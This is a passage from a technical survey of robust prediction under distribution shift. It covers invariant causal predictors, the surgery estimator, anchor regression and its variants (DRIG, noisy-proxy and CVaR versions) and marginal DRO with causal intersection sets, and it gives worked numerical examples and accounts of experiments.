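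Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove the general result in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. Let S be a set of features for which the distribution of Y given X_S is invariant, and let the uncertainty set U contain every distribution, with a density on the same space, that has this conditional distribution. Then f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S] has the smallest worst-case squared error over U among all continuous functions of all the features, including those outside S.

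To prove it, take any rival predictor f and any Q in U. The adversary builds a new distribution

Q′(X_S, X_N, Y) = Q(X_S, Y) · Q(X_N),

which leaves X_S and Y as they were but makes the other features independent of both. Q′ is still in U. Under Q′ the features in N contain no information about Y, so f_S is the best predictor and f has at least as large an error. The error of f_S is the same under Q′ as under Q, because it depends only on X_S and Y. For every Q, therefore, U contains a distribution on which the rival does at least as badly as f_S does on Q. The rival's worst case cannot be better.

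If S is the set of direct causes, the adversary can carry out this move with hard interventions that cut the other features off from Y. Bühlmann uses the linear case to describe causality itself as a kind of robustness. Suppose Y = Xβ + ε, where β is zero for every feature that isn't a cause, and interventions set X independently of ε. A predictor Xb then has the error

Var(ε) + E[(X(β − b))²].

The worst-case error is bounded only if b = β, because otherwise the adversary can stretch X in the direction of the difference and make the error arbitrarily large. The causal coefficients therefore solve a worst-case prediction problem, and one can define them that way without first specifying a causal graph.

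### Finding the regression to run

Given S, the theorem reduces a game over infinitely many distributions to a single regression of Y on X_S, fit to the pooled data from all environments. S can be read directly from a causal graph. Without a graph, finding S requires environments that differ enough to expose the unstable features.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues search for the subset S with tests like those of Peters and colleagues, but they choose the passing subset with the smallest validation error instead of taking the intersection of all passing subsets. When all environments are identical, their method uses every feature, while the intersection is empty, which leaves only the mean as a prediction. An exhaustive search took 0.067 seconds with 6 features and 1.57 seconds with 10. With 30 features, an exhaustive search was infeasible, and a greedy search took 1.21 seconds but had no guarantee.

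They also tried the method on the yeast data, predicting one gene's activity from the activity of others in strains held out from training. Pooling all the data and using every preselected gene worked well when the deleted gene was a cause of the target, but the invariant subset made fewer severe errors when the deleted gene was only correlated with the target.

Such a search can exclude only features whose relation to Y changed across the training environments. If every training hospital measures fever in the same way, the search keeps fever, and the predictor fails at a hospital that measures it differently. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues say that invariance at the test site is a strong assumption that cannot be checked with training data, and they doubt that any useful guarantee is possible without a similar one. When several causal parameters fit the training environments equally well,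 Kostin and colleagues bound the length of those parameters and also take the worst case over them.

### When the causes do not give an invariant prediction

The direct causes of Y form an invariant set only if the mechanism of Y does not change. In the running example, the new strain of the disease changed it. If such a change occurs between training environments, no subset is invariant, and with enough data the procedure of Peters and colleagues usually returns nothing. If the change first occurs after training, the training data contain no sign of it.

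Hidden confounding is a more common problem. Suppose each unit of a drug lowers a symptom score by 1, and the unrecorded severity H raises it:

Y = −D + 2H + ε, D = H + ν,

where D is the dose and H, ν and ε are independent with variance 1. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, give the formula for the bias of ordinary regression, which here is 2 · Cov(D, H)/Var(D) = 1. The fitted slope is −1 + 1 = 0, and the drug looks useless. At a hospital that sets doses without regard to severity, the fitted model has an error of 5 + Var(D), which grows with the spread of doses, while the true slope of −1 has an error of 5. The causal coefficient is still the robust choice, but regression on the causes no longer finds it.

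### Removing a mechanism from the prediction

Sometimes no useful subset of features is stable, even though the data contain stable information. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give the example of diagnosing lung cancer (L) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Cancer causes chest pain, which aspirin relieves. Smoking, which the records omit, raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing habits vary between hospitals.

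P(L | A, C) is unstable because aspirin use partly reveals who smokes, and how much it reveals depends on local habits. Using chest pain alone doesn't help, since pain depends on aspirin. The only stable subset of features is the empty one, which leaves the model predicting the average risk for every patient.

Their "surgery estimator" instead removes the unstable mechanism. It predicts as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use by intervention to the value on record:

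P(L | C, do(A)) ∝ P(L) · P(C | L, A).

Neither factor on the right depends on how doctors prescribe. For example, suppose 10% of all patients have cancer, but 20% of aspirin users at the training hospital do. Among aspirin users, 40% of those with cancer have chest pain, compared with 5% of those without. For an aspirin user in pain, the ordinary conditional probability of cancer is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.04), or 67%. The surgery estimator gives 0.04/(0.04 + 0.045), or 47%, which is correct at a hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking. The estimator still uses pain despite aspirin as evidence of cancer.

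With hidden variables, the training data may not determine such an interventional distribution. Subbaswamy and colleagues use the existing ID algorithm to check whether the data determine it and, if so, to derive its formula. They run the algorithm for every conditioning set and keep the stable predictor with the smallest error on held-out training data. If the search fails, no stable predictor of this kind exists. The method also covers some cases where the target's mechanism varies. If cancer rates differ between hospitals, for example, it drops P(L) as well and uses only P(C | L, A).

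A stable predictor need not have the smallest worst-case risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that their estimator has the smallest worst-case squared error when it reduces to regression on a stable subset or when its prediction does not depend on the variables with unstable mechanisms. The aspirin example fits neither case, since the prediction depends on aspirin use and no subset gives the same formula. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) therefore ranks stable predictors by their worst-case risk instead of their training error. It proves that the worst case occurs when the changeable variable becomes a deterministic function of its causes, which narrows the search from distributions to functions.

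### The costs of an unbounded set

In the infection example, dropping fever doubles the error at the training hospital, from 0.5 to 1. Using fever remains better for any γ between about 0.38 and 2.62. The causal predictor is worth using only if some hospitals fall outside that range and accuracy there matters. In a simulation by Subbaswamy and colleagues, ordinary regression also does better near the training environments, but its error grows quickly farther away. Shen and colleagues likewise object that causal prediction does poorly on moderately shifted data.

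Discarding fever can also be judged by its average error instead of its worst-case error. Suppose γ varies across hospitals with mean 1 and variance v. The average error of (X + F)/2 is then 0.5 + 0.5v, so discarding fever lowers the average error only if v exceeds 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models with normal noise, in which the invariant predictor has the lower average error once the environments differ enough. On a data set of school results, their method did no better than pooling, and they suspect the schools were too similar.

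A misspecified model class causes a different failure, as the running example shows. Age and drug are both causes of the outcome, so predicting the likelier outcome for each combination of age and drug gives the lowest error rate at every hospital, whatever its age mix. If the class contains that rule, ordinary training finds it given enough data, and the size of the uncertainty set makes no difference. But our class contained only two classifiers, and neither was better for both age groups. Replacing the game with ordinary training on the causes selects the original classifier, which is the wrong choice because the rival has the smaller robust risk under unbounded changes in age (0.30 against 0.50).

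Singh and colleagues also make this objection and add that the learner needs enough data to find the best predictor even when the class contains it. The problem gets worse outside the range of the training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use linear models partly because they can extrapolate to inputs that no environment contained. For patients over ninety, the accuracy of the prediction then depends on whether the relationship stays linear at those ages.

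Subbaswamy and colleagues defend unbounded sets because such sets don't require guessing how large a shift will be. A method built for shifts up to some size gives no guarantee for larger ones, and in medicine the developer may not know where a model will be used. This is a good argument when the graph is well understood and a large error would be dangerous. Some guesswork remains, though, because the learner must still know which mechanisms will stay fixed.

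Their test on bicycle rentals shows how much that knowledge matters. They assumed a causal graph and predicted each season in two years of data after training on the other three seasons of the same year. The surgery estimator had the smallest error in three of the eight tests. Anchor regression, a method for shifts of limited strength, was best or tied for best in the other five. In the test where ordinary regression did worst, its error was 47.7 and the surgery estimator's was 54.8.

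## Bounded interventions in linear causal models, 2018–2025

Anchor regression also builds its uncertainty set from interventions, but it limits their strength. It is a compromise between ordinary least squares and prediction from causes. In a linear model, the robust risk over such a set has a simple formula, and minimising it takes little more computation than ordinary least squares. Anchor regression was best or tied for best in five of the eight bicycle tests.

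### The anchor

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) calls a recorded variable A an "anchor" if it has no causes in the model. Examples are the hospital that treated a patient and the day of a measurement. The learner needs A only during training. An anchor may affect the features X, the outcome Y and any hidden variables H. An instrumental variable, which economists use to estimate causal effects, is more restricted because it may influence Y only through X.

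The model is linear. Each variable in X, Y and H is a weighted sum of the others, the anchor and some noise that is independent of the anchor, and every variable is measured from its mean. A predictor bX leaves the residual R = Y − bX. Regressing R on A splits it into a part P_A R that the anchor predicts and a remainder. If A records the hospital, P_A R is the mean residual at the patient's hospital. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

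E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ E[(P_A R)²].

At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. Raising γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between hospitals. As γ goes to infinity, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, which recovers the causal effect if the anchor is a valid instrument.

### Why the penalty is a worst case

With a single anchor, linearity means that the residual has the form R = N + mA. Here N collects the noise terms, and m is the amount by which the residual moves when A moves by one unit. Both depend on b. Since N and A are uncorrelated, the objective equals

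E[N²] + γm²E[A²].

Suppose an intervention replaces A with another variable v, also independent of the noise. The expected squared error becomes E[N²] + m²E[v²]. If v can be any such variable with E[v²] ≤ γE[A²], the largest expected squared error equals the objective above. Anchor regression therefore minimises a robust risk whose uncertainty set contains every shift of the anchor with a mean square at most γ times its training value.

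With several anchors, the bound applies in every direction at once, and the allowed shifts fill an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the training data and whose size depends on γ. If the anchors did not vary in some direction during training, the set contains no shifts in that direction, however large γ is. Least squares is the case γ = 1, so it also has a guarantee, which covers shifts as large as those in training.

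Unlike a divergence ball, the set can include hospitals with a value of A that no training hospital had, but the guarantee then holds only if the relationships remain linear at that value.

The estimate is easy to compute because the two parts of the residual are uncorrelated. The learner replaces X with X − P_A X + √γ P_A X, transforms Y the same way, and runs least squares. For hospitals and γ = 4, this keeps each patient's deviation from the hospital mean and doubles each hospital mean's distance from the overall average. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed records as artificial data from stronger interventions and warn that the usual standard errors and p-values from the regression on these records are not valid.

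### An example with numbers

Let X be the dose of a drug, H the unrecorded severity of the illness and Y a side-effect score. The anchor A measures how far a hospital's prescribing habits lie from the average. A and H are independent with variance 1, and

X = A + H, Y = X + H.

The causal effect of the dose is 1. The residual is (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H, so the objective is (2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)², and setting its derivative to zero gives

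b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ).

This coefficient is 2 at γ = 0, 1.5 at γ = 1 (least squares) and 1 as γ → ∞. If prescribing habits shift with strength s = E[v²], a coefficient b has risk (2 − b)² + s(1 − b)².

| Predictor | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (b = 1.5) | 0.50 | 2.75 | 25.25 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 (b ≈ 1.09) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
| Causal coefficient (b = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

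Anchor regression with γ = 10 has a smaller risk than least squares when s is above about 2.4, and a smaller risk than the causal coefficient when s is below 21. It therefore remains the best of the three even if the shift is twice as large as the learner estimated. At s = 10, the gain over the causal coefficient is about 9%, and the gain over least squares is threefold.

In this example a larger γ moves b towards the causal effect, but that changes if the anchor acts on the hidden variable. Suppose hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, so that H = A + U, X = H + V and Y = X + H, where A, U and V are independent with variance 1. The residual is now (2 − b)(A + U) + (1 − b)V. At s = 10 the risk is 11 for the causal coefficient, 1.67 for least squares (b ≈ 1.67) and 0.92 for anchor regression with γ = 10 (b ≈ 1.92). The causal coefficient does worst because it ignores the dose's value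 as a sign of severity. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example, in which the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every shift strength. The learner can tell from the hospitals' mean residuals which way to move b, without knowing which of the two models is right.

### Choosing γ

The theorem does not determine γ. If all variables are normally distributed, the objective equals a quantile of the expected squared error, which varies with the value of the anchor. Minimising the 90% quantile requires setting γ to the 90% quantile of a χ² distribution with one degree of freedom, about 2.7. For the 95% quantile, γ is about 3.8.

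Since real data are rarely normal, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing γ by cross-validation that holds out whole environments, so that all the data from one anchor level, such as a hospital, fall in either the training part or the test part. The learner fits the model for a range of γ, computes the chosen quantile of the errors across the held-out levels, and keeps the γ that gives the smallest quantile. Holding out random patients would test the model on hospitals already in the training data. The procedure assumes that future environments will differ from the training ones in much the same way as the training ones differ from each other.

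One test of anchor regression used 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The features were temperature, felt temperature, humidity and wind speed, and the anchor was the date. The model was trained on four of five consecutive blocks of time and tested on the fifth. A γ of about 2 minimised the 90% quantile of the daily errors, bringing it about 10% below that of least squares. For the 5% quantile, which describes the easiest days, the best γ was about 0.35. The 10% improvement is probably somewhat optimistic because γ was chosen on the same held-out blocks used to measure it.

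Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if the coefficients at γ = 0 and in the limit of large γ agree, every γ in between gives the same coefficients, so the choice of γ does not matter. Under a further condition that can be checked on the data, the risk then stays constant under any shift in the anchor's directions. In the first example, this would happen if severity had no effect on the side-effect score.

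### Differences in variance

Anchor regression responds only to differences in means. Suppose the records come from two hospitals of equal size and name the hospital, but contain no measure of prescribing habits. At the first hospital, all doctors follow one protocol, so A is always 0. At the second, they depart from it in both directions, so A has mean 0 and variance 2. The mean residual is then zero at both hospitals for every b. With the hospital as anchor, the penalty is therefore zero, and the method returns the least squares answer of 1.5 for every γ.

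The errors at the two hospitals do differ in size. The risk is (2 − b)² at the first and (2 − b)² + 2(1 − b)² at the second. The method of Shen and colleagues, called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), uses this difference. It minimises

(risk in the reference environment) + γ × (average excess risk of all environments over the reference),

where the reference is the environment with the smallest risk. Here the excess averages to (1 − b)², so the objective is (2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)², the same as when A was on record.

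Shen and colleagues prove that this objective is again a robust risk. Each environment has a matrix of the mean squares and mean products of its noise terms, which include the interventions. The uncertainty set contains all noise distributions whose matrix is at most the reference environment's matrix plus γ times the average amount by which the environments' matrices exceed it. The basic version of the theorem assumes that the reference environment has the smallest matrix. The objective is then also convex for γ ≥ 1, so gradient descent finds the minimum.

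If the environments differ only in their means and the reference has no shift, DRIG and anchor regression coincide. Otherwise DRIG's uncertainty set is larger and often covers many more directions. With two environments, anchor regression protects against extra shifts in at most two dimensions, while DRIG can cover every direction if the intervention affected every variable.

Their main experiment used measurements of gene activity in single human cells to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others. They trained on 11,485 unmodified cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with an intervention on one of the ten genes. The test environments came from interventions on other genes, which were not included in the model. From several hundred of these, they kept the 50 on which least squares, fitted to the unmodified cells, did worst. DRIG's worst-case error over these 50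 fell as γ rose and levelled off at a γ of about 5. Anchor regression also improved with γ but generally had a larger worst-case error. Choosing the environments where least squares did worst exaggerates the other methods' advantage over it, but does not obviously favour DRIG over anchor regression.

A smaller test used data from 784 intensive-care patients in four regions of the United States to predict heart rates for 67 patients at a Boston hospital. Anchor regression did no better than least squares fitted to the pooled data, and DRIG did better than both. The reference assumption did not hold in these data, so the basic theorem does not explain the result.

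When no data from the test site are available, Shen and colleagues leave the choice of γ to the user's expertise. If the test site can supply features without outcomes, a variant of DRIG chooses γ and the weight of each environment so that the mean squares and products of the features in the weighted training data match those at the test site.

### Anchors measured with noise

The variable that drives the shift is often unrecorded. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, give smoking habits and socioeconomic status as examples, and study what happens when the learner uses a noisy proxy instead.

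In the dosing example, suppose that the records contain W = A + e rather than A, where the error e is independent of everything else and has variance 1. Half of the variance of W then comes from A. When the learner regresses the residual on W, it finds only half of the part that A explains, (1 − b)²/2. The other half stays in the remainder, where it has weight 1. The objective becomes

(2 − b)² + (0.5γ + 0.5)(1 − b)².

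A learner who sets γ = 10 is therefore protected only up to a strength of 5.5. The coefficient is 1.15 instead of 1.09, and the risk at s = 10 is 0.95 instead of 0.91.

Setting γ = 19 would restore the intended set, but choosing this value requires knowing how noisy W is. Oberst and colleagues show that the noise level cannot in general be determined from the distribution of X, Y and W. With several anchors, the noise also changes the shape of the ellipsoid, which no single γ can correct.

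A second proxy solves the problem. Let Z = A + e′, with an error independent of the first. The errors then drop out of all three averages in

E[RW] · E[RZ] / E[WZ] = (1 − b)(1 − b)/1 = (1 − b)²,

which is the penalty that the learner would have computed from A itself. The general result requires that each proxy respond to every direction in which the anchors vary. Two proxies that each measure a different anchor do not help, because neither reveals the noise in the other.

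A test on real data involved predicting hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities from the weather. Models were trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth, which gave 20 combinations of city and test season. Temperature served as the proxy and was unavailable at test time. γ was chosen between 1 and 41 by leaving out one training season at a time. The choice was 41 in nine cases and 1, which is least squares, in the other eleven. Because only the two extremes were ever chosen, leaving out one of three seasons seems to be a poor way to estimate how strong the next shift will be.

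Over the nine cases with γ = 41, the mean squared error was 0.537 for least squares and 0.531 for anchor regression with temperature, which had the smaller error in six cases. Anchor regression also gave 0.531 when it used one or both of two noisier copies of temperature instead. The added noise was only a tenth of each copy's variance, so the experiment could hardly have shown the benefit of a second proxy.

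Another version did better by also using an estimate of the anchor's mean and variance after the shift. Its uncertainty set is an ellipsoid around that mean. Given the temperature statistics of the test season, it had an error of 0.525 and did better than least squares in eight of the nine cases. The improvement was only about 2%, and achieving it would require a good seasonal forecast.

### Shifts in new directions

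All these sets scale up the shifts seen in training. If a test shift is in a new direction, the training data may not determine the robust risk.

To see why, remove the variation in prescribing from the example, so that X = H in training. Every patient then has Y = 2X. Any causal effect β fits these records, because βX + (2 − β)H equals 2X whatever β is. Now a new hospital changes its prescribing habits with strength γ′. The risk of the predictor bX there is

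γ′(β − b)² + (2 − b)²,

which depends on the unknown β. Here the bound that Kostin and colleagues place on the causal parameters is needed. If β lies between −2 and 2, the worst case for a positive b is β = −2, and the quantity to minimise is γ′(2 + b)² + (2 − b)².

For γ′ ≥ 1 the worst-case risk is lowest at b = 0, where the predictor does not use the dose. At γ′ = 10 this predictor has a worst-case risk of 44, compared with 160 for least squares, which has b = 2. Anchor regression gives the same b and risk as least squares because it has no shifts to learn from. For small shifts least squares is nearly optimal. At γ′ = 0.1 its worst-case risk is 1.60, compared with 1.45 for the best choice, b ≈ 1.64.

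The general theorem has the same form. The worst-case risk is the anchor regression objective plus the penalty

γ′(K + ‖b_new‖)²,

where b_new is the part of b along the new directions and K is the greatest length that the undetermined part of the causal coefficients can have. Even the best predictor has a risk that grows in proportion to γ′ once γ′ is large. Beyond a threshold it sets b_new to zero and so abstains from using those directions. Anchor regression is optimal only in the limit where the new shifts vanish. For larger ones its worst-case risk grows faster than necessary, as does that of least squares.

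This protection depends on a bound that the user has to supply, and it can increase the risk. If the true effect in the example is 1, abstaining gives a risk of 14 at γ′ = 10, while least squares gives 10. Abstaining does better in the worst case because β might be negative. A doctor who knows that the drug cannot reduce side effects would want a different set of possible effects and would get a different predictor.

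Kostin and colleagues tested the method on gene-activity data from the same source that Shen and colleagues used. For each of 28 target genes, they used the three most strongly correlated genes as features. They trained on unmodified cells plus cells in which one of the three was knocked out, then tested on mixtures of that knockout and the other two. Each target had three training sets and four mixtures, for a total of 336 combinations. When the test data contained only the knockout from training, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When the mixture included any new knockouts, both did worse than least squares. The new method's error stayed relatively stable as the shifts grew stronger, and its lead grew with the share of new knockouts. Because real gene activity need not follow the linear model, these results add to the support the theorem gives the method.

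### Rare shifts and nonlinear models

The ellipsoid can also fit badly when the training environments do contain the relevant shift. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of environments shift by 1 in one direction and 10% shift by 3 in another. The mean squared shift is 0.9 in each direction. The set needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shift, whose square is 9, but it then also includes shifts of 3 in the common direction, where no training environment shifted by more than 1.

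Londschien replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their conditional value at risk, which is their average over the fraction α of environments where they are largest. With α = 0.1, the set contains the rare shift at γ = 1. The rest of the residual keeps its ordinary average, so an environment does not gain weight just because its outcomes are noisy. If the shifts are normally distributed, however, lowering α has the same effect as raising γ and makes the estimates more variable.

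The test case was taxi fares in New York. The training data were about six million trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as the anchor, and the test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while the overall error stayed about the same. This comparison matches settings by their error in April 2020, which a learner could not have known in July 2019.

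The same pattern appeared when Londschien replaced the linear model with boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) and with a neural network. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) had introduced the boosted version for hospital data, and *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) takes a different approach to nonlinear models. The objective can be made nonlinear by replacing bX with a general function of X, but the proof does not extend as easily, because it relies on the residual moving in proportion to the anchor. Without that, the mean residuals at the training hospitals do not determine the residual at a hospital three times as far from the average. Rothenhäusler and colleagues only conjectured that the nonlinear version would behave like the linear one, and Londschien likewise leaves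 the guarantee for trees and networks to a separate analysis.

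## Bounded changes in the distribution of chosen causes, 2019–2021

Anchor regression can limit the strength of a shift because its model is linear. Without a linear model, a learner can limit how much the mix of cases changes instead of how far their values move. For example, the learner may allow the share of old patients to double while assuming that outcomes for patients of a given age stay the same. The resulting set is a divergence ball over only the chosen variables, so the worst case cannot give extra weight only to the patients whom the model gets wrong.

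### Averaging before looking for the worst case

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) considers test populations that differ from the training population only in the distribution of the covariates, the inputs to the model. The learner can also let only some covariates shift, such as the country where someone took a photograph. If Z denotes the covariates that shift, the uncertainty set of marginal DRO contains every distribution Q that keeps P(rest | Z), the distribution of all other variables given Z, and whose density ratio Q(Z)/P(Z) never exceeds 1/α.

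The adversary can change only how often each value of Z occurs. All that matters about a model is therefore its expected loss at each value,

μ(Z) = E_P[ℓ(θ, V) | Z],

and the robust risk is the average of μ(Z) over the worst-off share α of the population:

R(θ, U) = inf over η of η + E_P[(μ(Z) − η)₊]/α.

Joint DRO has the same formula with the loss ℓ in place of μ(Z). Averaging the loss given Z first cannot raise the result, because (μ(Z) − η)₊ is at most the average of (ℓ − η)₊ given Z. If Z determines the loss, the two results are equal.

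In the running example, μ is 0.5 for old patients and 0.1 for young ones. With α = 0.5, the minimum is at η = 0.1, where the formula gives 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.26. This is the error rate at a hospital where 40% of patients are old, the largest share that a cap of 2 allows.

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference between marginal and joint DRO by fitting a line through the origin under absolute loss. In 85% of cases, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus standard normal noise. In the other 15%, X is uniform between −1 and 0, and Y is |X| without noise. Ordinary training gives a slope of 1, with an average loss of 0.80 for positive X and 1 for negative X. Joint DRO concentrates on the cases with the largest losses, most of which are noisy points with positive X that no line could predict. Marginal DRO concentrates on the values of X with the largest expected loss. For this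 line, those are the values below −0.4, and marginal DRO lowers the slope to predict them better. A slope of about 0.63, for instance, has an average loss of about 0.82 for both positive and negative X.

### Estimating the expected loss

With two age groups, the learner can estimate μ by averaging the losses within each group. If Z is a patient's exact age, weight and blood pressure, each combination may occur only once in the data. The obvious estimate of μ(Z) is then that one patient's loss, and putting it into the formula gives joint DRO again.

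Repeated labels would solve the problem. If m annotators label each of n inputs, Duchi and colleagues show that the estimate of a model's robust risk has an error of order 1/√n + 1/√m. But nobody can treat the same patient a hundred times, so they assume instead that μ changes smoothly with Z and let similar cases share their losses. Their estimator minimises

η + (1/α) { [(1/n) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ(Bᵢⱼ − Bⱼᵢ) − η)₊²]^(1/2) + (λ/n²) Σᵢⱼ ‖Zᵢ − Zⱼ‖ Bᵢⱼ }

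over η ≥ 0 and over an n-by-n matrix B of non-negative numbers. (A technical floor on the expression in braces is left out here.) The entry Bᵢⱼ is an amount of loss that moves from case i to case j, and λ is the price per unit of distance. Suppose a patient aged 70 has a loss of 1 and one aged 71 has a loss of 0. Moving half of the loss gives each of them 0.5 and costs little. A single mistake therefore counts for little unless the model also does badly on patients of similar age.

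The penalty λ reflects how quickly μ can change with Z. If λ is zero, all losses become equal and the estimator returns the ordinary average loss. If λ is very large, no loss is moved between training cases and the result is a form of joint DRO. Intermediate values give a compromise between the two. The objective is convex in η and B, and in θ if the loss is, so gradient descent can minimise it. However, the matrix B is large, with 4 million entries for 2,000 training cases.

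Duchi and colleagues square the excess losses to get an upper bound on the robust risk that they can estimate from single cases. But for a given α, the squared version corresponds to a χ² ball around P(Z) of radius 1/α² − 1, which is much larger than the original set. In the running example with α = 0.5, the radius is 3. The formula for category shifts from Hu and colleagues then gives 0.18 + 0.16√3, or about 0.46, instead of 0.26. This ball allows 89% old patients instead of 40%, and a learner who used it would switch to the rival classifier, whose risk is 0.30. The squared version is unnecessary with only two age groups, but the same α can give very different amounts of protection depending on whether the losses are squared.

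The larger set can also be useful. In a simulation, Duchi and colleagues trained models for the worst 15% of the population and tested them on the worst 5%. Of the versions of marginal DRO they compared, only the squared one still gave reasonable results.

Marginal DRO's guarantee on the fitted model is weak when there are many covariates. With d covariates, the bound on excess risk over the best model for the squared objective shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)). At d = 10, halving the bound takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as much data. The estimate improves faster when used as an upper bound on the risk of a given model, with an error of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension. The simulations were also more encouraging. With 50 covariates and more than 1,000 training cases, marginal DRO had a lower loss on the worst 5% than both ordinary training and joint DRO.

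Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, argue that the n² variables require too much computation for many applications, and that training on μ does not scale to deep networks, which can overfit the training data. They instead evaluate a finished model. On held-out cases, they fit a second model that predicts the first one's loss from Z, average the largest share α of the predicted losses, and correct the result using the actual losses on the same cases. The correction keeps the error of order 1/√n even if the predicted losses converge only at a rate of n^(−1/3). A hospital could use this evaluation to reject an unreliable model, but would have to find a better one by other means.

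### Marginal DRO on real data

Duchi and colleagues tested marginal DRO on three real data sets. In the first, the model predicted how similar people judge two words to be. Thirteen annotators had rated each pair, so the test could measure the worst-case error over word pairs against their average rating, without the noise of single ratings. Training used 1,989 individual ratings and α = 0.3. On the worst 5% of pairs, ordinary training gave nearly random predictions. Joint DRO reduced the error there by almost half, and marginal DRO reduced it further.

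In the second test, the models learned to predict wine quality from 1,500 red wines and were tested only on white wines. Marginal DRO had a lower loss than ordinary training and joint DRO, both on average and on the worst-off white wines, for values of λ from 0.1 to 300. But white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines and differ from them chemically, so no choice of α puts them in the uncertainty set, and the guarantee cannot explain the lower loss.

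The third task was to predict whether convicts would commit another crime. For each of seven attributes, such as sex or being young, Duchi and colleagues recorded the higher of two error rates, one for people with the attribute and one for people without it. With ordinary training, these rates ranged from 37.5% to 44.6%. Joint DRO raised the error on every attribute, by 1.2 to 10.9 percentage points. Marginal DRO, in the better of the two settings they report, lowered the error by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six attributes and raised it by 0.4 points on the seventh. That setting assumed a smoother μ than the other, so it was closer to ordinary training. Here, marginal DRO helped more by avoiding the harm done by joint DRO than by improving on ordinary training.

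### The intersection set

The formula for marginal DRO does not determine which variables the learner should put in Z, and a bad choice gives a guarantee against the wrong shifts. In the infection example, fever is an effect of the severity Y. A learner could still put fever in Z and compute a robust risk, but that risk is valid only if P(Y | fever) stays the same. P(Y | fever) changes at a hospital that gives everyone a fever-reducing drug, so the computed risk gives no guarantee about the error there.

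Singh and colleagues use a causal graph to make the choice. A domain expert supplies the selection diagram, and Z consists of exactly the variables to which the selection node E points. Their method, RISe (short for "robustness with intersection sets"), uses the uncertainty set

U = {Q ≪ P : Q = P(V | do(Z ∼ ν(Z))) and D(ν(Z)‖P(Z)) ≤ ρ}.

Here do(Z ∼ ν(Z)) denotes a soft intervention on Z, and D is a divergence. The first condition limits the kind of shift and the second limits its size.

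The set as written refers to interventions, which the training data do not contain. Singh and colleagues make two assumptions to remove this obstacle. The first is that there is no unmeasured confounding, so that P(V) is the product of the mechanisms in the graph. The second is that the shifted variables have no causes in the graph except E. They then prove that

U = {Q ≪ P : Q = ν(Z) · P(rest | Z) and D(ν(Z)‖P(Z)) ≤ ρ}.

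By the second assumption, the mechanism of Z is its marginal distribution P(Z). By the first, P(V) is P(Z) times the mechanisms of all other variables, so the product of those other mechanisms is P(rest | Z). The intervention replaces P(Z) with ν(Z) and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In the age, drug and outcome example, the set contains every distribution ν(Z)P(T | Z)P(Y | Z, T) whose age distribution is close enough to the one in training. The learner can estimate everything in this expression using data from P.

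The first assumption is stronger than this result requires. Suppose that the unrecorded severity of an illness affects both the prescription and the outcome but is independent of age. Then P(T, Y | Z) averages over severity in the same way at every hospital, so it stays the same when the age mix changes. If a hidden variable is correlated with age, however, P(T, Y | Z) can differ between hospitals. For example, if rich people live longer and also recover better, the old patients at the training hospital are richer than average. At a hospital that has many old patients for reasons other than wealth, those patients may fare worse than the old patients in the training data.

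Duchi and colleagues' method partly protects against this. It lets an unmeasured variable shift together with the covariates and assumes a limit, supplied by the user, on how much that variable changes the expected loss. The estimator then adds an extra penalty for every unit of loss moved, regardless of distance. As the limit grows, less loss moves, until the method becomes joint DRO. In a simulation with an unmeasured variable, assuming a higher limit helped more as the variable's true effect grew.

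The second assumption excludes many real shifts. For example, doctors prescribe according to age, so the drug has a cause in the graph and the result does not cover a change in prescribing habits. For such cases, Singh and colleagues suggest bounding the divergence of P(Z | causes of Z), but they leave the optimisation over these conditional shifts to later work.

If D caps the density ratio, the intersection set is the uncertainty set of marginal DRO. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their contribution to supervised learning as a causal interpretation of an existing method. They build on the 2019 version, *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*. The graph guides the choice of Z and gives a reason to believe that P(rest | Z) will stay fixed. They also derive new estimators for evaluating treatment policies.

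### Why the set is an intersection

Calling U an intersection requires a proof, because the definition bounds the divergence of Z alone, whereas an ordinary divergence ball bounds the divergence of all variables together. For f-divergences the two bounds are the same. If Q = ν(Z)P(rest | Z), the density ratio is

Q(V)/P(V) = ν(Z)P(rest | Z) / (P(Z)P(rest | Z)) = ν(Z)/P(Z),

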